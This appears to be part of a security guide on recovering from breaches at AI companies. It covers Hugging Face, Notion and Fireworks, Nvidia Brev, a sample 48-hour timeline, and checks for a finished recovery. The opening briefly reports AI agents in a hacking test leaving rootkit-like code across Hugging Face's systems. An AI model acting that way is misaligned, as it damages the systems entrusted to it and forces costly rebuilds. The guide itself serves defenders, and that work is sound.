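Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had left code from their hacking test across the company's systems, and staff struggled to distinguish it from a real rootkit. They rebuilt any machine they had doubts about. They probably rebuilt some machines that had no rootkit, but examining each one could have taken longer and still produced a wrong answer.

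Hugging Face also needed to work out from its logs what the agents had done. It first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The model helped staff reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

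Running the model in-house also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. A smaller company may not have the GPUs to run one, especially if its own cluster is under investigation, so it could arrange to rent clean machines elsewhere.

The Cloud Security Alliance, which wrote its account with Hugging Face's help, credits the recovery to replacing credentials on a large scale, replacing hosts instead of repairing them, and reconstructing the timeline with AI. One successful recovery can't show which of these mattered most. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since ensured that a serious alarm reaches someone on duty within minutes on any day. That change may matter as much as the others in the next attack.

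### Recovering from a supplier's breach

A company whose supplier has lost its data can't isolate or rebuild the supplier's machines. It can cut the connection, revoke credentials and find out what the supplier held. Notion, which makes workplace software, did this after the breaches at Fireworks AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
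|---|---|
| 2 | Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data |
| 3 | Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 | Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 | Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might also have accessed customer data |
| 8 | Fireworks confirmed which dataset was affected |
| 9 | Notion contacted the affected customers |

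Notion disconnected within a day, even though the loss still looked harmless, so the link was already cut when worse news came. It is less clear whether deleting the data was right. Deletion left less for another intruder to take, but two days later Notion needed to know what the data had contained and had to get the affected dataset from Fireworks. A customer in this position should save a copy, or have the supplier preserve one securely, before deleting anything.

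The dataset contained chats with Notion's AI, mostly without the names of the people or workspaces involved. Anyone who finds a key in a chat can use it, even if the names have been removed. Notion let affected customers review the chats and told them to replace any password or key they had pasted in.

According to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion's investigation found that it had. Responders should therefore ask a supplier what it actually stored, and assume it kept everything it received until it answers. More exposed data may also come to light after the first notice. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that by 17 November Notion had also disclosed that API keys for other companies' services were exposed.

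### What "no evidence of misuse" means

Developers rent and manage cloud machines through Nvidia's Brev platform. An intruder was active on the platform between 4 and 20 October 2026 and may have obtained the SSH keys Brev uses to log in to customers' machines. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that Nvidia replaced the keys on those machines and found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

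How reassuring that is depends on what Nvidia could check. Suppose a responder thinks there is a 30% chance that a thief used a stolen key, and a 90% chance that a complete set of logs would show the misuse if it had happened. The table gives the remaining chance of misuse if the responder searches the logs and finds nothing.

| Logs available | Chance of noticing misuse | Chance of misuse after finding nothing |
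|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90% | 4% |
| 60% of the machines | 54% | 16% |
| None | 0% | 30% |

A responder can truthfully report "no evidence of misuse" whether the logs are complete, partial or missing. This is a useful finding if the logs are complete and suggests a somewhat lower risk if they are partial, but without logs it means only that nobody could check. Even complete logs can't rule out that a thief has copied a key and is saving it for later.

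HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how the attack worked or how far it went. Some of the best evidence would be on customers' own machines, which normally record SSH logins. A customer should check those records from 4 October onwards and look for unfamiliar keys and accounts. Replacing Brev's key stops a thief from logging in with the old one but doesn't remove any key the thief added earlier.

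Hugging Face had stronger grounds for saying that it found no tampering with public models. Schneier on Security reports that investigators recovered the agents' own logs from an outside service the agents had used, and matched them with Hugging Face's records. An action missing from one set might therefore appear in the other, but the investigators could still count only the actions they recovered.

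A careful notice states which systems and dates the company checked. After a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of any effect on systems or data "outside Mixpanel's environment". That wording excludes the data Mixpanel held from the reassurance.

### A 48-hour timeline

Suppose the company with the 96-GPU training run also serves its customer-support model from the same group of clusters, and an alarm goes off at 02:00 on Saturday.

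| Time | Owner | Action or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:00 | Engineer on duty | Sees a data-processing node contacting a mining pool, cuts its connection and leaves it switched on |
| 02:40 | Incident lead | Learns from the logs that the break-in began at 17:00 on Friday and has reached two training nodes |
| 03:00 | Training lead | Stops the run and agrees to isolate all 12 training nodes |
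| 03:15 | Platform engineer | Revokes the shared administrator credential, the model-publishing token and the cloud role's sessions |
| 03:15 | Investigator | Starts copying memory and disks, and moves the logs to a separate account |
| 07:00 | Support manager | Takes the support model offline, because the administrator credential also opened its hosts |
| 12:00 | Platform engineer | Revokes the other 31 credentials on the list |
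| 18:00 | Platform engineer | Closes the entry route and starts rebuilding from an image made the week before |
| Sunday 04:00 | Platform engineer | Issues new credentials to the rebuilt serving hosts |
| 06:00 | Model lead | Confirms the support model's hashes and puts it back online |
| 09:00 | Finance lead | Finds $1,900 of unexplained charges on a model-provider key |
| 11:00 | Legal lead | Notifies the regulator and customers |
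| 14:00 | Training lead | Restarts the run from the checkpoint saved at 16:00 on Friday |
| Monday 02:00 | Incident lead | Tests the old credentials and keeps the incident open because one still works |

The support manager's decision leaves the company without the service for 23 hours, so staff have to answer customers themselves. The logs contain no record of anyone using the administrator credential on the serving hosts, but they have a two-hour gap on Friday night. Because of that gap, the legal lead also notifies customers, without proof that anyone read their conversations.

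The $1,900 bill was avoidable, since revoking the provider key at 03:15 would have taken a minute or two. The platform engineer didn't revoke it until noon because it didn't open any of the company's systems. But a key's reach also includes what a thief can spend with it, and at $30 a minute, the thief could have run up that bill in just over an hour.

The credential that still works on Monday is a Hugging Face token. An engineer had two with similar names and revoked the wrong one.

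### Tests of a finished recovery

The first test is whether every old credential fails. Someone has to try each one with a harmless request, because a note that a colleague revoked it isn't proof. They also have to check why the request was rejected, since a key that fails only because the tester's network is blocked may still work for a thief. LiteLLM's developers could have caught their unrevoked key this way, months before the attack that The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes. If a service records rejected attempts, the company should watch for them afterwards, because they can show that a thief is still trying a stolen key.

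The second is that no affected host predates the rebuild. The responder should take creation dates from the cloud provider, because an intruder could have changed a date stored on the host. A new host can also fail if its image was saved during the break-in, so the responder should check the image's date too. The list of hosts must include development machines and those rented from other suppliers, like the machines involved in the second breach that Greig reports at Fireworks.

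The third test requires every served model, its configuration and its chat template to match trusted hashes. A model that finished training while the intruder was inside has no trusted hash. The company can retrain it from an earlier checkpoint or accept the risk in writing, but it shouldn't create a new hash from the suspect files and treat it as trusted.

The fourth is that someone can explain all the spending since the break-in began by matching each charge to an application, a job or a person. The finance team should repeat the check when the final monthly bill arrives. The check should include small charges, because a few cents of requests to an unfamiliar model may mean a thief has tested a key the responder missed.
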